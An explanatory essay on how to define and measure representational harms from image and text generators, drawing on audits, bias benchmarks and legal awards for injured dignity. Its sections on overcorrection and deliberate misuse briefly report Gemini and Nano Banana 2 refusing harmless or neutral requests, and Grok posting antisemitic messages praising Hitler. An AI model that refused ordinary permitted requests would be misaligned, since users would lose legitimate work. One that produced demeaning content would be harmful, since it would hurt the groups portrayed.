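# How serious are representational harms from generative AI? Measuring them and weighing them against other risks

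## What representational harm is and what measuring it would involve

Representational harm is the harm a system does through the way it portrays a social group, for instance by stereotyping, demeaning or erasing it. The term comes from research on fairness in machine learning, and researchers now apply it mainly to generative AI, systems that produce text, images, audio or video. Most lists of AI risks include representational harm, but they share no agreed method for measuring how large it is or comparing it with a lost job or a lost life.

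Portraits from Stable Diffusion XL, an image generator released in 2023, are a simple example. Ding, Bent and Wendell, in *GLEaN* (2026), gave it 40 short prompts such as "a doctor", generated many portraits for each, aligned the faces and took the median value of every pixel to make one typical face per prompt. The typical doctor was a man whose skin scored 5 on a ten-step scale from light to dark, and no face in the set had lighter skin. The typical nurse was a woman whose expression software scored as happy. The six prompts that the researchers grouped under "criminal" (convict, felon, inmate, prisoner, drug dealer and gang member) all produced men with dark skin, at 8 or 9 on the scale. These composite faces show only a central tendency. They hide the variety among the portraits for each prompt, and the mix of faces changes with the model and the wording.

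These pictures may be harmful even though no employer, bank or court has refused anyone anything, and whoever typed the prompts got the pictures. A woman who practises medicine may find it wearing to see the default doctor shown, once again, as a man. People who see thousands of pictures of felons with dark skin may come to expect felons to look that way, and may act on that expectation when they sit on a jury. Or the pictures may help maintain a social order in which some groups count for less than others, whatever any particular viewer thinks or feels.

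### Allocative and representational harm

Solon Barocas, Kate Crawford, Aaron Shapiro and Hanna Wallach distinguished allocative harms from representational harms in a 2017 conference paper, *The Problem With Bias*, and researchers still use the distinction. *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* (2019) summarises their scheme, in which an allocative harm occurs when a system withholds opportunities or resources, such as jobs, loans or medical care, from certain people or groups. Su Lin Blodgett later wrote that a representational harm occurs when a system represents some groups less favourably than others, demeans them or fails to recognise that they exist. Crawford brought the idea to a larger audience in a keynote at the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems in December 2017. According to Gizmodo, the talk also traced connections from representational harms to allocative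 ones.

Representational harm can occur without allocative harm. *Beyond Behaviorist Representational Harms* (Chien and Danks, 2024) gives the example of an algorithm that marks a loan applicant as a credit risk but still finds them suitable for the loan. The applicant gets the money and so suffers no allocative harm, but the label may lead them to think worse of themselves.

For years allocative harm got most of the attention, partly because analysts can count lost wages and refused loans. In *From Fair Representation to Just Recognition in Generative AI*, Engelmann and Susser (2026) also attribute this focus to history, since most high-stakes systems used to make predictions for lenders, employers and courts. Chatbots and image generators convey meaning about any group a user mentions, which makes portrayal more pressing than it was.

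The two kinds of harm overlap, because how people are portrayed can affect who gets an opportunity. In *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias*, Alvero, Dennison and colleagues (2026) ran a hiring simulation with 570 American adults. Participants who had seen attractive AI-generated faces later rated real candidates as less hireable and recommended fewer of them for interviews. Anyone adding up the two kinds of harm needs to count such a lost opportunity only once.

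### Stereotyping, demeaning and erasure

Writers on AI sometimes use "harm" to mean what a system does and sometimes to mean what happens to people as a result. *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* (Corvi, Washington and colleagues, 2025) separates the two using the philosopher J. L. Austin's idea that to say something is also to do something. Saying "Can you pass the salt?" performs a request, which Austin called an illocutionary act. He called the effects of the request, such as someone passing the salt, perlocutionary. The paper classes stereotyping, demeaning and erasure as illocutionary acts, and representational harm as a perlocutionary effect of those acts.

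Stereotyping, on their account, presents members of a group as alike and different from other people, and treats the shared trait as a mark of authentic membership. The sentence "Gay men are not very masculine" does this because it implies that a masculine man is not properly gay. Stereotypes can also be flattering, as in the myth of the model minority. Demeaning a group lowers its standing by marking it as different, but doesn't make the trait a test of who belongs. Examples include calling bisexual people "messed up", comparing people to animals, and praise that reduces people to their bravery. Erasure presents a social order as simpler than it is, by lumping groups together or by denying that one of them exists, as when someone insists that bisexuality is not real.

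These definitions fit single utterances. Corvi and colleagues leave out images and patterns that appear only across many outputs, such as the one formed by the doctor, the nurse and the felon. A single picture of a dark-skinned felon isn't a claim about dark-skinned men, so any harm would come from the accumulation of hundreds of such pictures. The same three headings can still be applied to images, and *Going PLACES* (2026), a study of image generators with participants in the Global South, uses them to sort what participants found. Erasure came up most often, as models replaced culturally specific objects with the nearest Western equivalent. A participant from Karnataka, in southern India, reported a regional stereotype when a request for a bride in an Indian marriage produced only North Indian ceremonies. The most frequent demeaning pattern was a socioeconomic bias in pictures of places.

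Erasure is especially hard to pin down, because nobody can point at something absent. Liu, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *On Defining Erasure Harms for NLP*, argue that a charge of erasure always rests on a comparison with some better output. A summary of a meeting erases an employee's contribution only if a good summary would have mentioned it, and a translation cannot erase what the original never contained. They ask anyone who wants to measure erasure to spell out six things:

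- who or what the output erases
- which output is under examination
- what knowledge that output ought to reflect
- which unjust pattern it might repeat
- what alternative would repeat the pattern less
- how the output plays its target down by comparison

The measured size of a bias can depend heavily on the baseline chosen for comparison. *Beyond the Prompt* (2025) reports that Stable Diffusion XL, given one neutral prompt, produced 100 women in 100 pictures of nurses. *Newer Is Not Fairer* (Gupta and Brown, 2026) scores image models both by their distance from an even split between men and women and by their distance from the American workforce, where 87 per cent of registered nurses are women. Those 100 pictures are 50 percentage points from an even split and 13 from the workforce.

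For Corvi and colleagues, the basic harm is that a harmful social hierarchy becomes more firmly fixed at the moment the system produces the output. Changes in belief or feeling may come then or later. Any such output is therefore harmful by definition, but the definition doesn't help measure how much harm it does, since nobody can observe the fixing of the hierarchy separately from the output. Corvi and colleagues do accept that some effects, such as a decline in people's ability to take part in public debate, require studies of human behaviour over time.

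### Effects on thought and feeling

Chien and Danks instead locate the harm in people's minds. They surveyed existing definitions and found that nearly all pointed to observable behaviour such as derogatory language, discrimination or violence. They object that linking biased outputs directly to behaviour assumes people accept whatever they are exposed to, when readers bring beliefs, experience and some capacity to criticise what they read. Many definitions also leave it unclear whether a skewed portrayal causes inequality or merely reflects it. Chien and Danks would therefore count changes in thought, feeling and emotion that may result in harm, and treat behaviour as a symptom of those changes.

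Chien and Danks's extended example is a conversation about football. When asked for famous players, ChatGPT names Messi, Ronaldo and Neymar, all men. A girl who plays may conclude that she can't have a career in the sport, or feel more strain in trying to succeed at it. She could have either reaction without any change in her behaviour. Psychologists already have questionnaires for many such states. Chien and Danks list a Decision Regret Scale for people who have come to consider fewer options, a brief distress inventory for stress and a Social Phobia Inventory for fear of other people's judgement.

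The case for counting these states as harms is persuasive, since a person distressed by a portrayal is worse off even if nobody else acts on it. But Chien and Danks admit that these states are hard to measure. A self-esteem questionnaire doesn't measure the anxiety or depression that may follow from losing self-esteem. Researchers would have to question people before and after an exposure, perhaps follow them for years, and then attribute any change to one conversation among thousands. Chien and Danks also suggest that representational harms may have downstream effects, such as hate crimes and suicide, that are at least as grave as those of allocative harms. Confirming that hypothesis would require evidence about what people later do.

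### Three meanings of "size"

The disagreement over where the harm sits means that a question about its size can have three different answers.

Representational harm can be a wrong to a group's standing. Lawyers speak of dignitary harm when an individual's standing as an equal is injured. Engelmann and Susser defend a version of this view for whole groups, taken from the political philosopher Nancy Fraser, in which a portrayal is unjust when it helps stop people from dealing with one another as peers. Even an accurate portrayal can be unjust in this sense. Engelmann and Susser cite Safiya Noble's finding that an image search for "doctors" returned mostly men and one for "nurses" mostly women. The results roughly matched the gender makeup of those professions in the US at the time, but they argue that the images arguably still reinforced an association that keeps women in lower-status work.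 They concede that there are reasonable arguments against correcting the results. Evidence about standing comes from the history of a group's treatment, public argument, and the law, and does not depend on anyone being upset. Courts award damages for injured dignity, for example, and some legal systems protect groups from defamation.

The question can also concern experiential harm, the distress people report when a portrayal insults or hurts them. Surveys, interviews and psychological scales address this directly, but they rely on self-report, and people who have grown used to an insult may report little.

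A third reading is pragmatic harm, a measurable change in beliefs, attitudes or behaviour toward the portrayed group. The useful evidence compares people who saw a portrayal with people who did not. Experiments do this over minutes or weeks. Long-term studies of film and television cover years but leave more doubt about cause. Natural experiments remove some of that doubt by using an accident of timing or place, such as a broadcast signal that reached one valley but not the next.

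The three can occur separately. A slur may hurt its target without changing any bystander's mind, while a series of pictures may shift an employer's expectations without anyone in the depicted group seeing them. Audits count what a model produces in response to chosen prompts, which measures none of the three. Any estimate of harm needs this count, but someone still has to connect it to a harm. Katzman, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms*, found this gap in work on software that labels photographs, where researchers' methods did not reveal which harm they meant to measure.

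### What a measure has to do

An ordinal scale, which puts harms in order of severity, is enough for a company that can fix only one of two faults this month and has to know which is worse. To split a budget between them, the company has to know how many times worse one harm is than the other. That requires a ratio scale, which has a true zero and equal steps, as scales of weight and length do.

Existing metrics often look like ratio scales of harm but are not. Gupta and Brown report that four versions of Stable Diffusion showed women in 1 to 18 per cent of their pictures of scientists, against 48 per cent in the workforce, a shortfall of 30 to 47 percentage points. The largest gap is about one and a half times the smallest, but the model with the largest gap does not necessarily do one and a half times the harm. Metrics also do not convert into one another. *Toward Valid Measurement Of (Un)fairness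 For Generative AI* (2025) compares three measures of stereotyping in text and concludes that their scales are incomparable. One counts the words that set a group apart from the dominant group, while another tracks the emotional tone of words associated with a group.

The hardest task is to put a portrayal on the same scale as deaths and lost income. That scale could be money or years of healthy life, which health economists use to compare illnesses. They count a year with a given condition as some fraction of a year lost to death, and get the fraction by asking people which of two states of health is worse. A stereotype would need a similar weight. Without one, people can only use intuition to compare it with catastrophic risk, which is the chance of an event that kills or permanently disempowers very large numbers of people. Analysts usually size that risk by multiplying the event's probability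 by the loss it would cause, so even a small probability can yield a very large expected loss.

Engelmann and Susser would resist attempts to measure and weigh harms to people's standing. They quote Fraser's view that equal participation "cannot be calculated by an algorithmic metric or method" and that citizens have to argue it out. This is a strong objection to any formula that claims to certify a model as just, but a weaker one to rough comparison. Regulators and companies with limited budgets already compare harms when they choose which to work on, even if they don't assign numbers.

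Experimenters seldom report harm in any of these units. They report an effect size, which gives the strength of an effect on a common scale. To compare two groups, they usually use *d*, the difference between the groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individuals spread around the average. For example, Ding and colleagues showed their composite portraits to some people and a table of data about the same model to others. The first group spent an average of 56 seconds looking, and the second spent 83. The standard deviation was about 56 seconds, so the 27-second difference gives a *d* of roughly −0.47. To measure the link between two quantities, researchers use the correlation *r*, which runs from −1 to 1, where 0 means no linear link. If two groups are the same size, a *d* of 0.47 corresponds to an *r* of about 0.23.

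An effect size doesn't measure how long an effect lasts, how bad it is or how many people it reaches. The number of people can matter most. Chien and Danks point out that a tiny change in each person's likelihood of applying for a job may be negligible for that person but serious for the group. Suppose that pictures of male engineers made each of a million girls 0.1 percentage points less likely to apply for an engineering course. No girl would notice the change in herself, but together they would submit a thousand fewer applications. Doing the same sum for distress requires adding up harms to different people, which is called aggregation, and some moral philosophers deny that any number of small insults can be as bad as one death.

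## Audits of what models produce

To audit a model, researchers choose the prompts, run each one many times, label the people who appear in the outputs and compare the totals with a reference. Their choices at every step can change the audit's conclusion.

AlDahoul, Rahwan and Zaki (2024), in *AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization*, audited Stable Diffusion XL, the generator behind the composite portraits of the doctor and the nurse. They entered "a photo of a person" 10,000 times and trained software to sort the faces into six racial groups and two genders. The software classed 65 per cent of the faces as male, and 47 per cent as White, 33 per cent as Black, 5 per cent as Indian and 3 per cent as Asian. The researchers then generated 10,000 pictures for each of 32 professions. Men appeared in 90 per cent of the pictures for 16 of the professions, including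 doctor and professor. Most of the cleaners and security guards were Black. None of the pictures of a "terrorist" showed a White person, and most of the pictures for "criminal" and "poor" showed Black people.

Federico Bianchi and colleagues found much the same in 2023 with an earlier version of Stable Diffusion. According to AlDahoul and colleagues, that version associated attractiveness with White people, thugs with Black people and terrorists with bearded brown men. Bianchi's team also compared pictures of workers with American labour statistics, and Ding and colleagues cite the comparison as evidence that image models exaggerate the real gaps between groups. Both audits are now dated because they describe models from 2022 and 2023.

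### Prompts and labels

Small changes in a prompt's wording can reverse the result of an audit. In *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, Balestri (2026) gave two commercial generators four phrases that most people would treat as interchangeable, 400 times each. OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 drew men in 99 per cent of its pictures of "a human being" but in only 28 per cent of its pictures of "someone". An auditor who used only one of these two phrases would have reported a strong bias towards men or towards women, depending on the phrase.

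A prompt can also contain the stereotype under study. *Visualizing gamer identity through text-to-image AI* (He and Wang, 2026) found that six American and Chinese tools mostly drew gamers as young, masculine and absorbed in a screen in a private room. But its 20 prompts, based on social media posts, included "a person gaming alone in a dark room" and a young man who stays in his basement. Some of the isolation in the 1,200 pictures therefore came from the prompts.

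Most audits use software to label faces by how they look, not by how anyone identifies. The software seems to label apparent gender fairly well. In Gupta and Brown's study, one author checked 50 pictures by hand and found that the software had got 48 right. Skin tone is harder to label. Balestri noticed that the generators often put blush on women's cheeks, which made their skin measure as darker.

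On matters of taste, automated measures and human ratings can even differ on whether a model is improving. Alvero and colleagues compared generated faces with photographs of real people. By their automated measures, faces from Midjourney, a popular image generator, were more attractive than real ones, but the gap shrank from *d* = 0.88 in version 6 to 0.36 in version 8. In human ratings, the gap grew from 0.97 to 1.62 points on a seven-point scale.

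### The choice of reference

Whether 47 per cent is too many White faces or too few depends on what it is compared with. *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (2026), an audit of eight image models, puts the White share of the world's population at around 11 per cent. AlDahoul and colleagues found White people in 63 per cent of a sample of 88,714 pictures from the data used to train Stable Diffusion XL.

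| Reference | White share of the reference | Stable Diffusion XL's 47% by comparison |
|---|---|---|
| World population | about 11% | 36 points too high |
| Equal shares for six groups | 17% | 30 points too high |
| Training data | 63% | 16 points too low |

The finding on gender is more robust because it doesn't depend on the choice of baseline. Men appeared in 65 per cent of the pictures but in only half of the training sample, which is also the share an equal split would give them. AlDahoul and colleagues conclude that the training data cannot fully explain the model's biases.

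Audits of occupations usually compare a model's output with a national workforce, so the result can depend on the country chosen. *BAFIS* (2026) tested three image models in English and German and found no exaggeration relative to German labour statistics, although earlier work had found it relative to American ones. The earlier work also tested different models, so the choice of country may explain only part of the contrast. *The Digital Mirror* (2025) compared pictures from two generators with Finnish statistics, grouping occupations into five bands from female-dominated to male-dominated. The share of women in Ideogram's pictures fell within the real range in every band, but DALL·E 3, an OpenAI model from 2023, showed women in 3 per cent of its pictures of gender-balanced occupations.

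Images that match the makeup of the workforce will satisfy only people whose complaint is inaccuracy. People who agree with Engelmann and Susser that accurate images can still help keep women in lower-status work will want a different reference, perhaps an even split. But an even split would show half of all firefighters as women, which some viewers would call false. Auditors can report results against several references, but choosing between them is a moral decision.

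Averages can also hide how uniform the outputs are. A model that made every nurse a woman and every engineer a man could still produce similar numbers of women and men overall. For *Generating the Modal Worker*, van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues (2025) had four language models write more than 1.5 million short profiles of American workers in 41 occupations. In the profiles written by DeepSeek V3.1 and Mistral-medium, all the workers in the typical occupation had the same gender.

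### Who gets which part

An audit of stories can count which roles characters are given, as well as who appears. For *Laissez-Faire Harms*, Shieh, Vassel and colleagues collected 500,000 short stories in 2023 from five leading language models, including ChatGPT and Claude 2.0. The prompts covered school, work and relationships, and each had two versions. For school, one version described a single student who excels at a subject, and the other described a star student who helps a struggling one. Software extracted the characters' names and pronouns, and the researchers inferred race from first names using Florida's voter register.

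Characters from minority groups seldom appeared as the star but often as the person who needed help. Claude 2.0 made "Juan" the struggling student 1,380 times and the star once. This is strong evidence of a pattern, but the ratio is sensitive to small changes, because two more stories with Juan as the star would have cut it from 1,380 to 460. Shieh and colleagues also report that some groups were underrepresented in the simpler stories, relative to their share of the population, by up to two orders of magnitude.

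Other stereotypes don't show up in a count of faces by race and gender. Papazova, Hasan and Khorikian-Ghazari (2025), in *Biased AI generated images of mental illness*, asked three image generators for matching scenes from psychiatry and general medicine. Midjourney drew "an incident in a hospital" as ordinary emergency care, but drew the same incident in a mental health institution with wrecked corridors and hanging chains. The audit was small and relied on the researchers' own reading of the pictures.

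### Audits of newer models

Later audits show improvement in some areas but not in others. Gupta and Brown tested four generations of Stable Diffusion on the same 20 occupations. The male share of the pictures was 77 per cent in each of the first two generations, 81 per cent in Stable Diffusion XL and 70 per cent in Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. The White share rose from 57 to 62 per cent over the same period.

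Racial balance has improved least in pictures of a single unspecified person. In Balestri's audit of two commercial generators, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and GPT Image 1.5, software classified about 96 per cent of the faces from both as White. That is about twice the share that AlDahoul's team found in Stable Diffusion XL, though the two studies used different prompts and software. Gemini drew women 94 per cent of the time, while GPT Image drew men 71 per cent of the time. Racial gaps in attractiveness scores have also persisted. Alvero and colleagues tested 27 generators from 2022 to 2026, and both of their main automated measures scored White faces above Black and Nigerian ones in every model. The scoring software was itself somewhat biased, but the gap was much smaller when it scored real photographs.

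*Generative AI May Reinforce Social Biases in Software Engineering Education* (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT Image 2 and Google's Imagen 4 and found more variety in pictures of software teams than in pictures of a lone engineer. Both models usually gave teams a mix of skin tones, and GPT Image 2 showed no significant bias toward men in teams. One possible explanation is that a team picture has room for several kinds of people, while models asked for a single person keep producing the same kind.

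Language models now often make characters female where older systems made them male. *More Women, Same Stereotypes* (2025) found that ten models made between 65 and more than 80 per cent of their characters female, above women's share of the workforce. But *Investigating Gender Bias in LLM-Generated Stories via Psychological Stereotypes* (2025) found that male cues made up 61 per cent of the total. The first audit gave characters occupations and the second gave them personality traits, so the gender balance of AI stories may depend on what the prompt specifies.

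Including more women in a model's output does not remove stereotypes about what they do. *Once Upon a Bias* (Muthukumarana, Godaliyadda and colleagues, 2026) analysed 62,873 bedtime stories that 16 models wrote for a son or a daughter. Stories for sons contained more agency (initiative and assertiveness) and less communion (warmth and care for others).

Video has received less attention. *Gender Bias in Text-to-Video Generation Models* (2025) found that OpenAI's video generator Sora showed every secretary as a woman. A later audit, *VEAT Quantifies Implicit Associations in Text-to-Video Generator Sora* (2026), reports that Sora's associations for 17 occupations and seven awards mirrored the actual demographics of the people who hold them.

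### Overcorrection

In February 2024, Google's Gemini app produced pictures of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, and Gizmodo (2024) also reported an apparent refusal to draw White people. Google stopped the app from generating any images of people. Writing for the company in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, Raghavan (2024) explained that Google had tuned the app to show a range of people because its users live all over the world, but had failed to exclude cases where a range was plainly wrong. The app had also become so cautious that it refused harmless requests.

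An audit that used equal shares as its reference would have scored those pictures of soldiers well because they were diverse, even though they were false and arguably insulting to the people whom the Nazis persecuted.

A milder form of the error persists in text. Van der Linden and colleagues found that 85 per cent of the software developers Gemini 2.5 generated were women, against 20 per cent in the American workforce. The same model still reproduced stereotypes, making 99.9 per cent of its housekeepers Hispanic. Averaged over all four models, the White share of workers was 31 percentage points below the real figure and the Black share 9 points below. Because Black workers make up a smaller share of the workforce, the 9-point gap removes most of them from many occupations.

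Attempts to correct outputs through the prompt have had mixed results. The Sora study found that instructions against bias weakened the model's associations overall but sometimes shifted harmful ones onto already marginalised groups. Barve, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Can we Debias Social Stereotypes in AI-Generated Images?*, had a language model rewrite prompts according to a checklist of stereotypes. Scores on their stereotype index fell by 51 to 69 per cent, depending on the type of prompt. The same checklist guided the rewriting and the scoring, so some of that fall was to be expected. Many of the 17 people interviewed for the study found the stereotyped pictures closer to what they had in mind.

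### Defaults and requests

The findings so far concern defaults, meaning what a model supplies when a prompt leaves something open. People can also ask for a particular portrayal, and models follow some of these requests better than others. *IMPLICIT-Bench* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,831 sets of three prompts. Each set describes one scene neutrally, then with a stereotyped attribute, then with the opposite attribute. In scenes where the Chinese model Qwen-Image always drew the stereotype by default, it followed 97 per cent of requests for the stereotype and 54 per cent of requests for its opposite. When asked for a female removal worker, it drew a man every time.

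Newer models showed the same defaults. On a scale from 0 to 5 for how stereotyped a neutral picture was, GPT Image 2 averaged 3.49 and Stable Diffusion 3, from 2024, averaged 3.22. These scores are weak evidence about ordinary use, because Dai and colleagues had kept only scenes for which Qwen-Image had already produced a stereotype. It had not done so for roughly two thirds of the original 4,705 scenes.

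Some people also use generative AI to produce harmful content deliberately. In the summer of 2025 the American watchdog Media Matters found racist TikTok videos, some with millions of views, that appeared to come from Veo 3, Google's video generator. In July, Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, posted antisemitic messages and praised Hitler. xAI apologised and blamed an update to the bot's instructions, while Musk said that Grok had been too compliant with users. Both users' requests and a fault in the product therefore contributed to the Grok episode.

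Neutral prompts would have revealed little about either incident. Estimating the harm from deliberate abuse requires knowing how many people try to make demeaning content, how often the model complies and how far the results spread. Refusals block some of this content, but they can also block neutral requests. Google's Nano Banana 2 returned no picture for 21 per cent of the neutral prompts in *IMPLICIT-Bench*, mostly ones about race, religion and professions. DALL·E 3 would not draw a person with a severe mental illness at all, and Papazova and colleagues ask whether such rules reduce stigma or add to it.

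### Whether bias benchmarks measure harm

Developers often replace open-ended audits with a benchmark, a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule. A well-known benchmark for bias is BBQ, the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering. A typical item is a passage about two people from different groups, followed by a question about which of them did something discreditable. In one version, the passage doesn't contain the answer, so the correct response is that it can't be determined. In the other, the passage contains the answer, and the model should give it even if it contradicts a stereotype.

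A model can do well on such items just by reading carefully. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ranked 53 models on 56 benchmarks to test for this. If two benchmarks measure the same thing, they should rank the models in a similar order. The ranking by accuracy on BBQ resembled the rankings on reasoning tests more than those on other bias tests. So a rising BBQ score may show only that models have become more capable. This matters because the BBQ score is often the only bias result that companies publish with a new model.

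This doesn't prove that BBQ is the flawed benchmark. Desai and colleagues also found that safety benchmarks with the same stated subject often agree only weakly, perhaps because "bias" covers several different things. *Toward Valid Measurement Of (Un)fairness For Generative AI* recommends defining the harm, and the differences between people that could justify unequal treatment, before choosing a metric. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) reviewed 445 language model benchmarks and found that poor definitions were widespread, so the problem isn't limited to bias research.

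*Understanding and Meeting Practitioner Needs When Measuring Representational Harms* (Harvey, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 12 people who evaluate language models, most of them at technology companies. All 12 had rejected public tools because the tools did not fit the system they were evaluating. One had opened a dataset meant to reveal gender bias and found that many of the samples merely contained gendered words. Half were uneasy about using public tests because the answers may have been in a model's training data. Twelve interviews cannot show how common these problems are, but the complaints are consistent with the statistical evidence.

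One of the 12 described ending up with a number and then having to decide "when will this number become problematic?" Nobody has an answer, and statistical significance does not provide one. Gupta and Brown compared OpenAI's GPT-image-1 with the Stable Diffusion models on five occupations. Men appeared in 68.5 per cent of the pictures from GPT-image-1 and 84.5 per cent of those from the Stable Diffusion models. The difference of 16 percentage points is highly significant, yet Gupta and Brown call it small because it scores 0.08 on Cramér's *V*, an effect size for counts that runs from 0 to 1. The score is low partly because they had only 100 pictures from GPT-image-1 and 2,000 from the others. These figures do not measure whether the Stable Diffusion pictures leave anyone worse off than the GPT-image-1 pictures do. Setting a threshold for concern would require evidence about how different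 proportions of men in pictures affect the people who see them.

Audits measure frequency, and only for the prompts the auditor chose. Turning a frequency into a number of pictures requires knowing what people ask for. Papazova and colleagues cite an estimate that people were generating about 34 million images a day in 2024. If one in 10,000 showed a criminal, and the generators behaved like Stable Diffusion XL, they would have produced 3,400 such pictures a day, more than half of them of Black people. The "more than half" comes from the audit, but no audit can measure how much harm one of those pictures does.

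## What courts award for injuries to dignity

Courts and tribunals regularly award money for insults. A British employment judge may have to decide how much to award an employee for a racist remark at work, even if the employee lost no pay and never saw a doctor. These awards are the closest thing to a price list for dignitary harm. But judges set them for people whom somebody had singled out, and the AI-generated pictures and stories that auditors count usually aren't about anyone in particular.

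### Why the law compensates without proof of loss

In *Ashby v White* (1703), an English voter sued the officials who had turned him away from the poll. The candidates he favoured had won anyway, so he couldn't show any loss. Chief Justice Holt still thought he should get damages, and the House of Lords eventually agreed. Holt compared the wrong to a cuff on the ear, which entitles the victim to sue even though it costs him nothing, not even the price of a plaster.

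This rule exists partly because a victim of slander may have lost a great deal and be unable to prove any of it, since people who stop trusting or hiring someone after hearing a rumour seldom explain why. It also reflects the principle that a right would be worth little if anyone could breach it without paying damages whenever the victim was lucky or thick-skinned.

American lawyers call several injuries to dignity dignitary torts, a tort being a civil wrong for which the victim can sue. Jotwell, a journal that reviews legal scholarship, lists defamation, false imprisonment, offensive battery, the intentional infliction of emotional distress and four kinds of invasion of privacy. *The Puzzle of the Dignitary Torts* (Abraham and White, 2019) observes that lawyers have hardly analysed the dignity these torts protect, and attributes this largely to the common law, in which claims develop one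 type at a time and are hard to merge. *Re-Imagining the Dignitary Torts* (Sugarman and Boucher, 2019) argues that the torts do share a core, emotional distress from an attack on one's dignity. According to *A Missing Piece of the Puzzle of the Dignitary Torts* (2019), some of the older claims survive under public accommodations statutes, which bar businesses such as hotels and restaurants from discriminating against customers.

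American law has no general claim for an injury to dignity. Someone insulted by a chatbot must bring the claim under a particular tort or statute and meet its conditions.

### Presumed damages, nominal damages and concrete injury

Presumed damages are money that a court awards without proof of loss, because the law treats the wrong as harmful in itself. They are best known from defamation cases, where the US Supreme Court restricted them in *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974). A magazine of the far-right John Birch Society had falsely called the Chicago lawyer Elmer Gertz a Leninist and implied that he had a criminal record. The Court called defamation law "an oddity of tort law" because it allowed compensation without evidence of loss, and worried that juries would use such awards to punish unpopular opinions.

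Since *Gertz*, plaintiffs in such cases can recover presumed damages only if they show that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the possibility. Otherwise, they must prove actual injury, which includes humiliation, mental anguish and damaged standing as well as lost money. Gertz proved knowing or reckless falsehood at a second trial, and the jury awarded him $400,000.

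The restriction doesn't apply to statements on purely private matters. In *Dun & Bradstreet v. Greenmoss Builders* (1985), a credit agency had wrongly told only five subscribers that a building firm was bankrupt. The Supreme Court upheld $50,000 in compensatory or presumed damages and $300,000 in punitive damages, almost as much in total as a magazine had to pay for its attack on Gertz.

Courts award nominal damages to recognize that someone violated a right, even when the plaintiff can't prove any injury. In *Carey v. Piphus* (1978), officials in Chicago had suspended pupils from school without a proper hearing. The Supreme Court held that pupils who couldn't prove this had injured them should get no more than a dollar. In *Uzuegbunam v. Preczewski* (2021), it held that a claim for nominal damages can allow a lawsuit over a past violation to continue. The dollar isn't an estimate of how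 bad it is to suspend a child unfairly, and larger awards may also be partly symbolic.

*TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021) made it harder to sue over some intangible harms in federal court. TransUnion, a credit agency, had put alerts on the files of people whose names matched names on a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers. Sergio Ramirez found out when a car dealer refused to sell to him. A jury awarded more than $7,000 to each of the 8,185 people in his class, about $60 million in all. The Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that only 1,853 of them had suffered a concrete injury from the alerts, because TransUnion had sent their reports to other businesses. The other 6,332 had the same false label on file, but no business had seen it in the period the case covered.

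An older decision, *Allen v. Wright* (1984), is closer to representational harm. Black parents argued that the government stigmatised them by giving tax exemptions to private schools that discriminated by race. The Supreme Court accepted that stigma can be a serious injury but held that only people who had personally been refused equal treatment could sue over it. Otherwise, the Court reasoned, a Black person in Hawaii could challenge a tax exemption for a school in Maine. Most complaints about how a model portrays a group have the same form as the one the Court rejected.

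### The Vento bands

British employment tribunals have the most explicit scale of awards for injured dignity. When an employer discriminates unlawfully, the tribunal can make an award for injury to feelings. The law firm Shoosmiths describes this award as a remedy for humiliation, degrading treatment or distress. The employee claims lost earnings separately, so the award covers only the harm that has no market price.

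The scale takes its name from *Vento v Chief Constable of West Yorkshire Police* (2002), in which the Court of Appeal set out three bands. The presidents of the tribunals update the figures every year. *Employment Tribunal awards for injury to feelings and psychiatric injury* (Walker and Clarke, 2026) gives the figures for claims presented on or after 6 April 2026.

| Band | Type of case | In 2002 | From April 2026 |
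|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | Less serious, such as a single isolated act | £500 to £5,000 | £1,300 to £12,600 |
| Middle | Serious, but not enough for the upper band | £5,000 to £15,000 | £12,600 to £37,700 |
| Upper | The most serious, such as a long campaign of harassment | £15,000 to £25,000 | £37,700 to £62,900 |

Awards in exceptional cases can exceed the upper limit. Every figure is now about two and a half times what it was in 2002, but the proportions between the bands are still those the Court of Appeal chose that year. The Employment Tribunals (2017) explained that the court had invited them to adjust for inflation and for a general uplift in damages.

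Angela Vento's own case belongs in the upper band. She was a probationary police officer whose superiors bullied her and then dismissed her, and she became clinically depressed. The tribunal gave her £50,000 for injury to feelings, on top of other sums. The Court of Appeal cut the £50,000 to £18,000 because the total was out of line with awards for physical and psychiatric injuries.

In *Base Childrenswear v Otshudi* (2019), a single act led to an award in the middle band. An employer dismissed a photographer after three months, partly because of her race, and gave a false reason. She received £16,000 for injury to feelings. The employer argued that a single act belonged in the lower band, but the Employment Appeal Tribunal held that the effect on her mattered more than the number of incidents.

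The same principle kept an award down in *Komeng v Creative Support* (2019). A care worker whose employer had held back his training because of his race received £8,400, then the top of the lower band. He argued that the discrimination was serious enough for the middle band. The appeal tribunal upheld the award because it had to reflect how much he had been hurt rather than how badly the employer had behaved.

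These figures can also be compared with awards for bodily injuries. Judges in personal injury cases use guidelines whose 2024 edition suggested roughly £60,000 to £67,000 for losing the sight of one eye. Leaving aside lost earnings, an employee at the top of the upper band therefore gets about as much for injured feelings as an accident victim gets for that injury. This equivalence is a convention among judges who wanted the two scales to be roughly consistent, and nobody has tested it by asking victims which injury they would rather have.

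### What an award measures

An award can reflect what the victim felt, how badly the defendant behaved, a wish to deter others, or a wish to declare publicly that the victim was wronged. Anyone using awards to measure harm needs to know which of these an award reflects.

In Britain, an award for injury to dignity mainly compensates the victim for what they felt. Under *Armitage, Marsden and HM Prison Service v Johnson* (1997), which set out the principles before *Vento*, tribunals should compensate the victim without punishing the employer. They should also avoid very low awards, which would reduce respect for the law against discrimination. The award is therefore partly for public vindication, though tribunals do not state how much of it is for that purpose. The conduct always has some relevance too, because a long campaign of harassment usually hurts more than one remark.

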